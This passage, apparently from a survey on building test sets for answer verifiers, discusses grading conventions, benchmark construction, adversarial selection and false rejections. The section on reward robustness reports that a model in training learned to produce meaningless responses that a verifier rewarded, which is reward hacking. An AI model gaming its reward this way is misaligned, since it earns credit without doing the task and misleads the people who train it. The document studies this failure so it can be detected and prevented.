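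| Liu and colleagues, C | 1% tolerance for floating-point variations | cut off, repetitive, irrelevant, refusing, or reasoning with no final answer |
| Zheng and colleagues | equal under an unspecified rounding tolerance | cut off, repetitive, refusing, or negating their own answer |

All of these prompts require every part of a multi-part answer. Zheng and colleagues also let the parts appear in any order unless the question specifies one.

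In the earlier example, the candidate 3.146 differs from the reference 3.14 by 0.2%, so it passes under prompt C if the tolerance covers ordinary rounding. Under prompts A and B, the verdict depends on what "appropriately" means, because the numbers match to one decimal place but not to two. The general prompt leaves the decision entirely to the model.

The prompts also differ on incomplete answers. If a response reasons to the end but never states a final answer, it is invalid under prompt C. Prompts A and B have no invalid category, so the response is presumably incorrect under those. Liu and colleagues count invalid responses as incorrect in their main results, so the difference disappears there, but it would matter to a builder who reports the categories separately.

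A more serious conflict arises when the reference is faulty. In all four prompts, Liu and colleagues tell the verifier that the reference is always correct, but their annotators could label an item invalid because its reference was wrong or seriously incomplete. If the candidate matches such a reference, a verifier that follows the prompt accepts the candidate and gets the item wrong.

### Learning the rule from errors

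A developer can try to infer the conventions from labelled examples instead of writing them all in advance. In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) observe that 1 + 3.14 is not equivalent to 1 + π in an exact calculation, but may be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. They treat such unstated assumptions as something a verifier can learn from its recurring errors.

Their method runs a verifier on 5,000 labelled examples and collects the verdicts that disagree with the labels. A language model groups similar errors and drafts a "rule card" for each recurring pattern. The card describes when the rule applies, how to compare the answers and when to abstain, with supporting examples and counterexamples. The same model turns the card into code if the comparison can be exact, but if it needs judgement, the card becomes guidance in the verifier's prompt. The system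 adopts new code only if it produces no new errors when rerun on the labelled examples, and it never changes the underlying model's parameters.

One card covers a question asking for a torque in newton metres, where the reference is "6.79Nm" and the candidate is "6.79". The resulting rule accepts the answer without a unit because the question specifies the unit. During testing, the code runs first, and the language model GPT-5.4-Mini judges only the cases where all the code abstains.

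Zhao and colleagues tested the finished verifier on four benchmarks with 8,295 items in total:

| Benchmark | Benchmark's own prompt | Learned prompt | Learned prompt and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench | 96.30% | 96.20% | 96.75% |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 90.29% | 90.49% | 92.43% |
| SCI-VerifyBench | 86.76% | 86.80% | 89.92% |
| VerifierBench | 90.77% | 91.66% | 93.11% |
| Average | 91.03% | 91.29% | 93.05% |

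Most of the improvement comes from the code, which added 1.76 points to the average. AutoVerifier leads the strongest competitor on each benchmark by between 0.10 and 0.53 points, though Zhao and colleagues write that it beats the best existing verifiers by a large margin. On VerifierBench, 0.10 points is about three items.

These scores measure agreement with the benchmarks' labels, which is not always the same as correctness. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the reference is the genotype "AaCCRr" and the candidate is "AaCCrr". Capital and small letters stand for different versions of a gene, so a verifier that ignores capitals makes a biological mistake, and a rule that preserves them makes it more accurate under any sensible definition. The torque rule is closer to a convention. Another benchmark could require units in every answer, and a verifier could follow either rule without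 being wrong about the torque.

The learned code made 2,665 decisions on the benchmarks and never disagreed with a label, though it would be wrong wherever the label was. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 of the remaining disagreements, 20 from each benchmark, and attributed 53 to annotation problems or ambiguity and 27 to the verifier. They were judging their own system, so they may have been generous to it. If the same split held for all of the roughly 585 remaining disagreements, about 390 items, or nearly 5% of the total, would have disputed labels or unclear questions. A verifier could then gain several points by learning how annotators usually resolve such cases, without getting any better at recognising correct answers.

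There is some evidence that the learned rules are not just the conventions of one benchmark. Zhao and colleagues built the rules from separate data, and the rules improved accuracy on all four benchmarks. The same code also raised the average of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, from 89.31% to 91.62%. But verifier datasets may share conventions, so success on several doesn't show that the conventions are right. A practical advantage of the method is that people can read the rule cards and reject a convention they don't want.

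The builder of a new set should write the conventions first and give the verifier the same rule as the annotators. Otherwise, a verifier that has learned another benchmark's conventions will lose points for following them.

### A sample rule

The rule below is one possible set of choices, written for annotators who label short factual and mathematical answers.

> Read the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, then choose **correct**, **wrong** or **undecidable under this rule**, and note the number of the clause that decided it. (1) Choose "correct" if the candidate would give someone asking this question all the relevant information in the reference without misleading them, and "wrong" if it wouldn't. Clauses 2 to 11 take priority over this one where they apply. (2) Ignore the working. If the candidate corrects itself, judge the last answer. If it offers alternatives without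 choosing, or never gives a final answer, choose "wrong". (3) Follow any numerical precision or tolerance in the question. Otherwise, round the candidate's number to the precision of the reference and require a match. Years, counts and sums of money must match exactly. If the reference is an exact fraction, root or multiple of π, reject a rounded decimal unless the question asks for one. (4) Convert units before comparing numbers. If the question names a unit, the candidate must use that unit or give none. If the question doesn't name one, reject a measurement without a unit. (5) Accept unreduced fractions and rearranged expressions unless the question asks for a particular form. (6) Accept a less specific answer only if the question doesn't ask for the missing detail. (7) Look up any added fact or detail. Accept true additions, but choose "wrong" if any addition is false. (8) Ignore expressions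 of uncertainty if the candidate gives a single answer. (9) If the question asks for every part, require them all, in any order unless it specifies one. If it asks for one example, accept any example in the reference. (10) Enforce only the formats that the question requests. Ignore boxes, capital letters and punctuation unless they change the meaning. (11) Choose "undecidable" if the reference seems wrong or incomplete, if two reasonable readings of the question lead to different labels, if you can't check an added fact, or if the clauses conflict. Write down the reason and don't guess. The builder will repair or remove the pair, and report how many pairs received this label.

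## Where the candidate answers come from and what a score can then say

After writing the rule, a builder needs candidate answers for people to label. These can come from four sources: unedited model outputs, answers edited by a person or a model, outputs on which several verifiers disagreed, and answers that people wrote to defeat a particular system. Each source exposes different errors, so a verifier's score depends partly on which sources the builder used.

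| Source | Main cost | Errors it finds | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real outputs | labelling many easy answers | common ones, at their natural frequency | rare ones |
| Edited answers | checking that each edit did what the editor intended | those the editor planned for | those nobody thought of |
| Disagreements | running several verifiers over a large pool | those that only some verifiers make | those that all of them share |
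| Answers written to defeat a system | skilled writers' time, and many discarded items | weaknesses that ordinary outputs rarely reveal | weaknesses of other systems |

### Real outputs and edited answers

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built the standard test set in *VerifyBench* from real model outputs. They had 22 models answer 8,000 questions from 41 datasets, which gave 176,000 responses. A language model provisionally labelled each response correct or wrong, and people checked four responses to each question, two with each label. The finished set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response.

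Responses are easy to generate, but if only 5% of them are difficult, a builder who samples at random has to label about 1,600 to find 80 difficult ones. Using a program's verdicts as the final labels would save this work but add the program's mistakes to the set. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers collected from a model turned out to be right.

An editor can create difficult cases by rewording a correct answer without changing its meaning, or by changing one detail to make a minimal pair. The intended label is known in advance, though someone still has to check it. Edited answers can also expose verifier faults that real outputs would rarely reveal. For example, the audit in *Where the Verifier Fails* found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, as a checker with a relative tolerance of 0.01% would. Few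 models miss a large number by exactly one, so a random sample would probably have missed this fault.

### Building VerifyBench-Hard

A builder can also let verifiers find the difficult cases. Yan and colleagues did this for VerifyBench-Hard, the companion to their standard set, in four steps:

1. Eighteen open models answered the questions, producing about 1.45 million responses.
2. Five language models judged the responses against the reference answers: Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B. Yan and colleagues kept the responses on which two of the five disagreed with the other three.
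3. They chose 2,000 of these by stratified sampling, which means sampling separately from each subject area and source dataset.
4. At least two people labelled each response without seeing a provisional label, and a more experienced annotator settled disagreements. Yan and colleagues then removed unsuitable items, which left 1,000.

Of the 1,000 responses, 291 are correct and 709 wrong. Yan and colleagues attribute the imbalance to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers.

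Most verifiers score much lower on the hard set:

| Verifier | Helped select the hard set? | Standard set | Hard set | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 95.80% | 71.80% | −24.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | yes | 94.00% | 65.40% | −28.60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | yes | 92.35% | 62.40% | −29.95 |
| Llama-4-Scout | yes | 90.01% | 48.50% | −41.51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | 83.25% | 54.70% | −28.55 |
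| gpt-oss-120b | no | 95.85% | 87.90% | −7.95 |
| GPT-4o | no | 93.15% | 72.60% | −20.55 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | no | 92.55% | 87.90% | −4.65 |
| Math-Verify (rules) | no | 66.95% | 76.00% | +9.05 |

The base rate explains some of these changes. A verifier that rejected everything would score 50% on the standard set and 70.9% on the hard one. This difference helps Math-Verify, which errs mostly by rejecting right answers. GPT-4o's 72.6% on the hard set is less than two points better than rejecting everything.

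### What selection by disagreement does to the scores

The five models used to select the items were bound to score badly on them, because they split three to two on every item. Two or three of them were right each time, so their average accuracy at selection had to be between 40% and 60%. In the published test they average 60.6%, compared with 91.1% on the standard set. That is just above the 60% maximum, so some of their verdicts must have changed between selection and testing.

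This limit doesn't apply to models outside the five. Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b score almost the same on the standard set but differ by 16 points on the hard set. Of the two, only Qwen3-32B was used to select the hard items, so we can't tell how much of the gap reflects a real difference in ability.

The disadvantage may even depend on the prompt. Liu and colleagues' prompt raised Qwen2.5-72B's score on the hard set far more than it raised the score of DeepSeek-V3, which had no part in the selection. We would expect this if the selection had picked out answers that Qwen2.5-72B misjudges with one particular prompt, although the new prompt may just suit that model better.

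Selection by disagreement also leaves out any wrong answer that all five models accept, because they agree on it. The three-to-two rule excludes wrong answers that four of the five accept, too.

These missing errors can outnumber the ones that the method finds. Suppose five models judge 10,000 outputs, and people then label samples to estimate how often a sixth verifier is wrong:

| Verdicts of the five models | Outputs | Sixth verifier's error rate | Its errors |
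|---|---|---|---|
| unanimous | 9,000 | 3% | 270 |
| four to one | 600 | 20% | 120 |
| three to two | 400 | 40% | 160 |

The three-to-two group has by far the highest error rate but contains only 160 of the 550 errors. A builder who looked only at this group would miss the other 390. These numbers are invented, but evidence suggests that language models share many of their mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes.

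### VerifierBench and its error patterns

Liu and colleagues also selected responses by disagreement when they built VerifierBench, but in two rounds. They collected more than 1.3 million responses from 53 models. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave verdicts without written reasoning, and Math-Verify gave an additional verdict on some mathematics datasets. Liu and colleagues discarded every response on which the verdicts agreed.

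DeepSeek-V3 then judged the remaining responses with several prompts, this time writing out its reasoning. If its verdicts agreed, the response went into a pool for training verifiers. Liu and colleagues removed duplicates and questions with no clear answer, then gave human annotators about 5,000 of the responses on which DeepSeek-V3's verdicts still differed. Most were wrong answers. Further filtering left 1,092 correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid items.

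The three Qwen2.5 models again scored lower because they were used in the selection. They average 59.7% on the finished set, where rejecting every answer would score about 61%.

VerifierBench also shows how a builder can learn from disagreements. The annotators gave a reason for each label, and Liu and colleagues sorted the reasons into more than 30 error patterns. In one pattern, a response names the right option in a multiple-choice question but follows it with unrelated text, and the verifier wrongly accepts it. Another pattern involves intervals that differ only in whether they include their endpoints. A builder who knows such a pattern can easily find or write ten more examples.

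Liu and colleagues used the patterns to generate training data for their verifier, CompassVerifier. This raised the accuracy of the seven-billion-parameter version on VerifierBench from 84.0% to 86.4%. No test item appeared in the training data, but the patterns seem to come from the same 5,000 annotated responses as the test set. The verifier was therefore trained on the kinds of error that the test contains, and some of the gain may not carry over to other data. A builder who improves a verifier this way should test it on newly collected answers.

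### Answers written to defeat a system

People can also search for a system's weaknesses themselves. For *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) held a competition to write trivia questions that people could answer but language models couldn't. The writing tool showed several models' answers as each writer typed, so the writer could keep editing until the models failed. Someone building a challenge set for a verifier could similarly show writers the verifier's verdict as they edit a candidate answer.

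This method takes a lot of expert work. Crowdworkers had often written ambiguous questions in earlier trials, so Sung and colleagues recruited experienced trivia writers and had an editor check their work. Teams of trivia experts then answered the questions and reported faulty ones. After these checks, 182 of the 399 submitted questions remained.

An ambiguous question can defeat a model without revealing any weakness. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi, so people do badly on it too. To separate such questions from useful ones, Sung and colleagues devised AdvScore, which measures whether questions are easy for people and hard for models. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a skill β for each person or model, and a difficulty θ and a discrimination γ for each question:

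P(correct) = σ(γ(β − θ))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Someone whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a larger γ makes that chance change more sharply with skill. The score for one question is:

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ is a skilled person's probability of answering correctly minus a skilled model's, where "skilled" means above the average of their own group. δ lowers the score and measures how much expert people differ in their probability of answering correctly, which can be a sign of ambiguity. κ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for questions that separate strong from weak test-takers. If models do better than people, both μ and the score are negative.

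Sung and colleagues applied AdvScore to four sets of difficult questions, using models up to 2024, and found that only two sets were still harder for models than for people. Their own set scored 0.31 and TrickMe, an older trivia set, scored 0.13. FM2, a fact-checking set, scored −0.07, and Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions, scored −0.21. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020, but its score then fell sharply, while FM2 and Bamboogle had been negative since 2022. The score of their own set fell least over the five years, but its writers worked in 2023, so most of that period is not evidence of how the set ages.

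AdvScore rates questions, but the same test works for answer pairs if verifiers and people both judge whether the candidate matches the reference. With a small set, a builder can compare how often each group agrees with the label. If informed people also get a pair wrong, the builder should check the label and the rule before counting the pair as a verifier error.

### For and against selecting hard cases

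Adversarial selection is any method that picks items because some system fails on them. The main argument for it is that it makes good use of limited labelling time. It also separates verifiers that score similarly on ordinary answers. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, neither of which helped select the items, are 0.4 points apart on VerifyBench's standard set and 6.9 points apart on the hard one.

One argument against this method is that it partly causes the low scores. Yan and colleagues interpret the fall in scores as evidence of substantial room for improvement, but the selecting models would have scored 60% or less at selection however good they were. Verifiers also disagree on ambiguous questions and faulty references, so the method collects these along with the real errors. That may be one reason why only half of the 2,000 sampled responses were kept in VerifyBench-Hard. The items also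 become dated as models improve, so Sung and colleagues call for periodic updates, citing Bowman and Dahl (2021) among others.

On balance, adversarial selection is a good way to find faults and to compare verifiers that were not used to choose the items, but it is a poor basis for claims about how accurate verifiers are in general.

### When a more accurate verifier is a worse reward

A fixed test set is also limited when the verifier supplies rewards. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured verifiers on a fixed set and then trained models with them to compare the results.

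The fixed set has 8,000 examples, made by taking 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical training datasets and generating two responses to each. GPT-4o labelled the examples. To check its labelling, two people judged a separate sample of 1,000 examples, 200 of them from general science. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.93 between GPT-4o and the two human judges.

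Huang and colleagues tested three rule checkers on the answers from one strong reasoning model. Precision was above 99%, but average recall was 86%, and it fell to 78% on the hardest of the four datasets.

They then added a language model to recheck the answers that the rules had rejected. The table gives the precision and recall of three such models on these answers, and the result of using each one in training.

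| Model that rechecks rejections | Precision | Recall | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 49% | steady improvement |
| the same model, trained as a verifier | 73% | 62% | improvement, then collapse |
| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | steady improvement |

With the rules alone, the model in training averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model raised this to 57.3%. The version trained as a verifier was more accurate on the fixed set, but the model in training reached at most 55.6% with it. In a second experiment with different training questions, the average was 55.5% with the trained verifier and 58.7% with the untrained one.

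Huang and colleagues found the cause by having GPT-4o score 1,000 responses at each checkpoint. After about 450 training steps, the verifier's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores fell. The model had learned to produce meaningless responses that the verifier accepted. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning high rewards by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task.

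Higher accuracy didn't always lead to trouble. xVerify-3B was the most accurate of the three, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. It returns a verdict without writing out any reasoning, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this leaves less text for a misleading response to influence. They also tested verifiers directly on 13 types of meaningless or manipulative response. Verifiers that write out reasoning accepted some types often, in one case 77.9% of the time, while xVerify-3B accepted about 1% or less of the main types. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model also accepted many, but the model being trained didn't exploit this and may have been too weak to find those flaws.

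Yan and colleagues found a closer match between test scores and training results. They trained a three-billion-parameter model with five different verifiers, and those with higher VerifyBench scores generally produced larger improvements. But the scores ranged from 61% to 95%, a much wider gap than between Huang and colleagues' first two models. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test for reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi conclude that accuracy on a fixed set predicts only roughly whether training will help. Small differences in accuracy can be misleading, although large ones are informative.

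### Why a fixed set misses new answers

A fixed set contains answers that models have already given, but a model in training keeps producing new ones, and the rewards push it towards whatever the verifier accepts.

Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts a strange type of response that makes up one in 10,000 of a model's outputs. A random sample of 300 outputs has a 97% chance of containing none, and the error lowers the verifier's true accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. But if training samples 10,000 responses per step, this type will appear about once per step on average.

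One appearance can have a large effect if training compares each reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, as Wang and colleagues' method does. Group relative policy optimisation, a common method of this kind, uses the formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the question is hard, the verifier might reject seven of eight answers but wrongly accept the strange one. The mean reward is then 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. Training makes the strange answer more common, so the verifier rewards it more often. After enough steps, an answer that was too rare to appear in the test set may make up most of the model's output.

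The effect of a verifier flaw depends heavily on how reliably a response can exploit it. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers planted flaws in a verifier. When the model could trigger a flaw every time, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, but it didn't learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time.

A verifier's error rates can also change without any exploitation as the answering model improves. A better model's wrong answers may be more plausible, and it solves harder problems whose right answers are more difficult to match. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier's false-acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the answering model became stronger. The same verifier rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

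But that verifier had no reference answers, and Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that the same shift occurs in verifiers with references. Huang and colleagues provide some support, because their rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models. Another study in the survey used faulty tests of code, and the share of false acceptances didn't grow over 800 training steps.

### Choosing the sources and refreshing the set

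The following procedure combines the four sources so that each makes up for some of the others' gaps. The sample sizes are suggestions.

1. Collect several thousand outputs from the models that the verifier will judge. Include the strongest available, because their right answers may be harder to match.
2. Draw 200 to 300 of these at random and label them all. Report this sample separately, as the estimate of accuracy in ordinary use.
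3. Run several different verifiers on the rest, such as a rule checker and language models from different families. Leave out any verifier that you plan to test. Take items from every level of agreement, including unanimous verdicts, and have people label them without seeing the verdicts.
4. Write down why each wrong verdict was wrong, and group the reasons into patterns. If a pattern has too few examples, edit answers to make more.
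5. If the verifier will supply rewards, ask people to write answers that defeat it, and add responses that contain no real answer. Report the false acceptances among these separately, because a model in training can turn one rare flaw into a common one.
6. Record the source of every pair, the model that produced it and the verifiers that helped to select it. Report scores by source.
7. Collect new outputs whenever the answering model changes. During training, label a sample at regular intervals and compare the labels with the rewards. If the rewards rise but the share of right answers doesn't, stop and read the responses.
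8. Keep part of the set fixed and replace the rest, with a version number for each release. Run the older verifiers on every new version so that their scores remain comparable. Keep some pairs that every current verifier gets right, because a later one may fail on them.

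## Correct answers: exact matches and rephrasings

A challenge set needs two kinds of correct answer, scored separately. Exact matches test whether the verifier works at all, and rephrasings measure how often it rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer.

A combined score can hide how often a verifier rejects correct rephrasings. The text rules in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* had a false-rejection rate of 56% overall but probably 96% on the rephrasings alone. With 300 exact matches in the set instead of 61, the same rules would have had an overall rate of 21%.

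### Exact matches as a control

Exact matches serve as a control, a test whose right result is known in advance. A verifier should accept every exact match, so even a few rejections point to a fault, such as an extraction step that can't find the answer. Esther Xin, an independent researcher, notes in the preprint *Where the Verifier Fails* that one standard evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers. That figure comes from a guide by the software company Hugging Face, which attributed the rejections to problems parsing LaTeX, the markup language for formulas.

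Language models can fail the control too. *Judging the Judges* (2024) gave judge models answers copied word for word from the reference lists of a trivia benchmark, and some judges rejected some of them. Those models are now old, but the test is quick enough to repeat with any new verifier.

A control needs only a few pairs, but they should cover each kind of answer in the set because a fault may affect only dates or only formulas. If a verifier rejects 15% of exact matches, there is a 96% chance that it will reject at least one of 20 pairs. Some of the 20 should place the answer inside a full response, since a bare copy of the reference doesn't test whether the verifier can extract the answer. If the verifier fails the control, the builder should repair it before reading any other score, because the same fault may also be causing it to reject rephrasings.

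### Types of rephrasing

The table gives a working list. The interval and the algebraic expression come from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the verifier of that name. "Four albums" comes from *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024), which adapts the judging rules of trivia competitions for use with language models. The other examples are invented.

| Type | Reference | Candidate | The two stop matching if |
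|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing and punctuation | 3,500 | 3500 | the comma marks a decimal |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | "<" becomes "≤" |
| Algebraic form | (1 − p²)/3 | (−p² + 1)/3 | a minus sign disappears |
| Units | 2.5 km | 2,500 m | the question names a unit |
| Number words | 1,000,000,000 | one billion | "billion" has its older meaning, a million million |
| Alias | Mark Twain | Samuel Clemens | the question asks for a pen name |
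| Abbreviation | World Health Organization | WHO | the question asks what the letters stand for |
| Word order | Germany's invasion of Poland | the invasion of Poland by Germany | the countries change places |
| Sentence for phrase | Canberra | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | the sentence adds a false claim |
| Dependent on the question | four albums | four | the question doesn't mention albums |

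The candidate in each pair should differ from the reference answer in only one way. If it converts the unit and also turns a phrase into a sentence, a rejection doesn't show which change caused it. The builder should also record the type of change in each pair, because a verifier that handles unit conversions correctly may still reject every alias.

Multiple-choice questions have their own type of rephrasing, in which the candidate gives the text of the right option instead of its letter. The protocol in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* gives such an answer 0.3 out of 1 if the answer box has the text without the letter, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject it.

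Equivalence that depends on the question is easy to overlook because many verifiers never receive the question. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) includes a grading prompt for science problems, with instructions to accept equivalent algebra, close rounding, other names for a compound and matching units. But the prompt supplies only the two answers, so the model has to guess whether "four" can stand for "four albums".

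*PiC* (Pham, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) measures how much context matters for short phrases. "Massive figure", for example, can mean a large number or a huge shape. The paper builds a balanced set of phrase pairs that may or may not mean the same thing in a given sentence, and tests six language models by comparing their numerical representations of the two phrases. Average accuracy was 51% using only the phrases, about the same as guessing, and rose to 63% when the sentence was included. A builder should therefore store the question with every pair of answers, and separately score the pairs whose equivalence depends on the question.

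### Where automatic measures disagree with people

Li and colleagues had people judge 42,090 model answers that didn't match the reference exactly. For each of seven older measures, they then looked at 63 cases in which the measure and the human label disagreed. In 56 of the 63 cases for exact match, people had accepted an answer that the measure rejected. One such answer was "as being satirical", where the reference was "By labeling it satire". Another was "Bergen county, New Jersey", where the reference was "Bergen" and the question asked which New Jersey county contains a certain airport.

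Counting shared words is more flexible, but it treats every word as equally important. "Joseph Biden" has a word-overlap F1 of 0.5 with "Joe Biden", and so does "2021" with "Jan 20, 2021". The rules in *PEDANTS* accept the name and reject the incomplete date, so no F1 cut-off can get both right.

Other measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts and are similar for texts of related meaning. These measures recognise many rewordings, but they also gave high scores to pairs such as "apple" and "pear" or "left" and "right". Such a measure could do very well on a set made up only of rephrasings, because the problem shows up only on wrong answers.

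The language-model judges made different mistakes. Prometheus 2, an open judge model, often rejected "No." when the reference was "No". It also rejected "four" for "four albums", although the question asked how many albums Talking Heads had recorded by November 1980. GPT-4 agreed with people most overall but accepted "2018" for "March 25, 2018" when the question asked for a date. These results are from 2024 and are weak evidence of current models' error rates, but the pairs are still good test cases.

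Li and colleagues also built a cheap alternative, a small classifier that predicts the question type and the applicable judging rule, then sets how much word overlap to require. It processed 10,000 answers in about a minute, while GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120. The classifier's vocabulary is limited to its training data, so if "chilly" didn't appear there, it can't match that word to "cold".

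### How many rejected answers were right

To find false rejections, Xu and colleagues had a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. They kept 226,000 responses that had an answer in the required box but were rejected by Prime Verifier, a widely used rule checker. Two language models then judged each response against the reference. Both accepted about 87,000 of them, the 38.5% that Gupta and Joshi cite. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

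The hand check makes the count of 87,000 false rejections credible, but it didn't cover the other 139,000 rejected responses, which may include right answers that one of the models missed. The paper's abstract also gives the 38% as a share of all the model's responses, when it is a share of the rejected ones. The model answered each of 250,000 problems four times, for a total of a million responses, so the confirmed false rejections were about 9% of all responses.

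A language model sorted the causes into seven groups with 31 subtypes. The most common cause was ordinary language in one of the answers, as when the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the candidate was "odd". Next came formatting differences, such as missing spaces, and then differences in notation, such as intervals and inequalities.

Some of the listed examples are correct only if rounded values are accepted. Xu and colleagues accept 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%. A rule that requires exact values would reject both, which would lower the 38.5% figure.

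Mathematics may also be one of the easier subjects for rule checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite average recall of 86% to 93% on mathematical answers but 35% to 58% on general science. A builder working outside mathematics should expect more false rejections and include more rephrasings.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether fixing these errors improves training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV rechecking the answers Prime Verifier rejected. Adding TinyV raised accuracy from 58.6% to 68.7% on a benchmark of 250 questions chosen because their answers are hard to verify. On three ordinary mathematics benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.2 points, though Prime Verifier graded those three, so the true gain may be larger. For a version of the model specialised in mathematics, the gains were 6.4 points on the hard-to-verify benchmark and 1.6 points on the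 ordinary ones. False rejections seem to matter most where an answer can take many forms.

### Rewriting answers by construction

For formal answers, a builder can create rephrasings that need no human label. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin takes a reference answer and makes a change that can't alter its mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop or using another LaTeX command for the same fraction. If a verifier rejects the changed answer, that must be a false rejection.

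The audit used 4,990 reference answers. Xin generated 2,000 of them because sets and intervals were rare in the existing datasets. The 43 transformations, in 14 groups, covered features such as spacing, fractions, roots and sets. Some preserved the meaning, and some added things that a verifier may not claim to handle, such as a box or a unit. Others, including the off-by-one changes, made the answer wrong on purpose. Four implementations returned 307,420 results in total.

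Xin counts a rejection as an error only if the verifier claims to handle that form. The string normaliser, for example, doesn't claim to handle sets, so rejecting a set doesn't lower its score. This is a fair way to look for bugs, but it means that the four acceptance rates, from 53.8% to 95.2%, describe different collections of pairs. The paper says they come from identical inputs. From its figures for the forms outside each verifier's claims, we can calculate the rates on all 31,266 equivalent pairs:

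| Implementation | Pairs in forms it claims to handle | Accepted, of those pairs | Accepted, of all 31,266 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser (DeepSeek-Math) | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87% |
| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | 42% |

The string normaliser's lead disappears when it is tested on the same pairs as the others. Acceptance on the claimed forms shows whether the program does what its developers intended, while acceptance on all pairs shows how it would treat a model that writes its answers in any of these forms. A model in training gets no reward for a correct set if the verifier can't parse sets, whether or not the documentation mentions this limit.

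Xin also separates a rejection from a failure to return any verdict, which happens when the program crashes, can't parse the answer or runs out of time. The implementation that compares text, then numbers, then algebra returned a verdict on 87.3% of the equivalent pairs, and all of those verdicts were correct. Its problem is parsing, so loosening its comparison wouldn't help. The distinction also matters for wrong answers, because if crashes counted as rejections, a program that crashed on every wrong answer would have a false-acceptance rate of 0%.

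The two failures can affect the same answers. Where this implementation and the string normaliser both returned a verdict, they disagreed on only 0.4% of pairs, so the normaliser must have rejected nearly all of the roughly 4,000 pairs on which this implementation gave no verdict. If a training system treats a missing verdict as a reward of 0, the model being trained receives almost the same rewards from either program.

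Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX setting. Adding a full stop or a line break to a correct fraction made it reject the answer. Half of the test pairs were variants of this kind, so the 93.0% partly reflects how common they were. The setting rejected 37% of the whitespace and punctuation variants and about 3% of the others. If only one pair in ten had been such a variant, they would still have caused about 59% of the failures, and overall acceptance would have been 94% instead of 80%. These failures are probably also the easiest to fix.

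### What construction can't certify

Constructing a pair by rewriting an expression in an equivalent form can replace human labels for formal equivalence, which covers most of the notation, algebra, unit and spacing pairs in a challenge set. This guarantees that the two expressions have the same value, but not that both answer the question. For example, one group in Xin's audit consists of unreduced fractions, which are wrong if the question asks for the simplest form.

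The equivalence rule must also specify whether two answers with the same value always count as equivalent. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) treats three LaTeX spellings of one half as the same answer but 0.5 as a different one, and acknowledges that this rule may mislabel equivalent answers. A pair that Xin's method certifies as equivalent could be labelled wrong under this rule.

In ordinary language, no rewording preserves meaning in every context. Replacing "big" with "large" keeps the meaning of "a big house" but not of "a big sister". Even experts sometimes have to reconsider whether a differently worded answer is correct. Li and colleagues describe a clue on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* about a fibre-optic instrument that a surgeon uses to look inside a patient. The reference answer was "laparoscope", and the judges first rejected a contestant's answer of "endoscope", then accepted it.

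This limit explains why the audit and *TinyV* found different leading causes of false rejection. Xin tested only formal rewrites and found that spacing was the most common cause, while Xu and colleagues examined real outputs and found that it was ordinary language. A set made only of constructed examples would miss the most common cause in Xu's data.

### Writing a rephrasing and checking its meaning

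Pham and colleagues offer a good model for rephrasings in ordinary language. They hired 13 linguistics experts to rewrite phrases from Wikipedia, each shown in its passage. The experts had to keep the meaning while using as few of the original words as possible. Separate crowdworkers then checked every rewrite, and five other experts reviewed the ones the crowdworkers disputed. The team kept 28,325 of the 30,042 rewrites. The whole project cost about $30,000, or roughly a dollar for each rewrite kept, so checking 80 rephrasings this way would be cheap.

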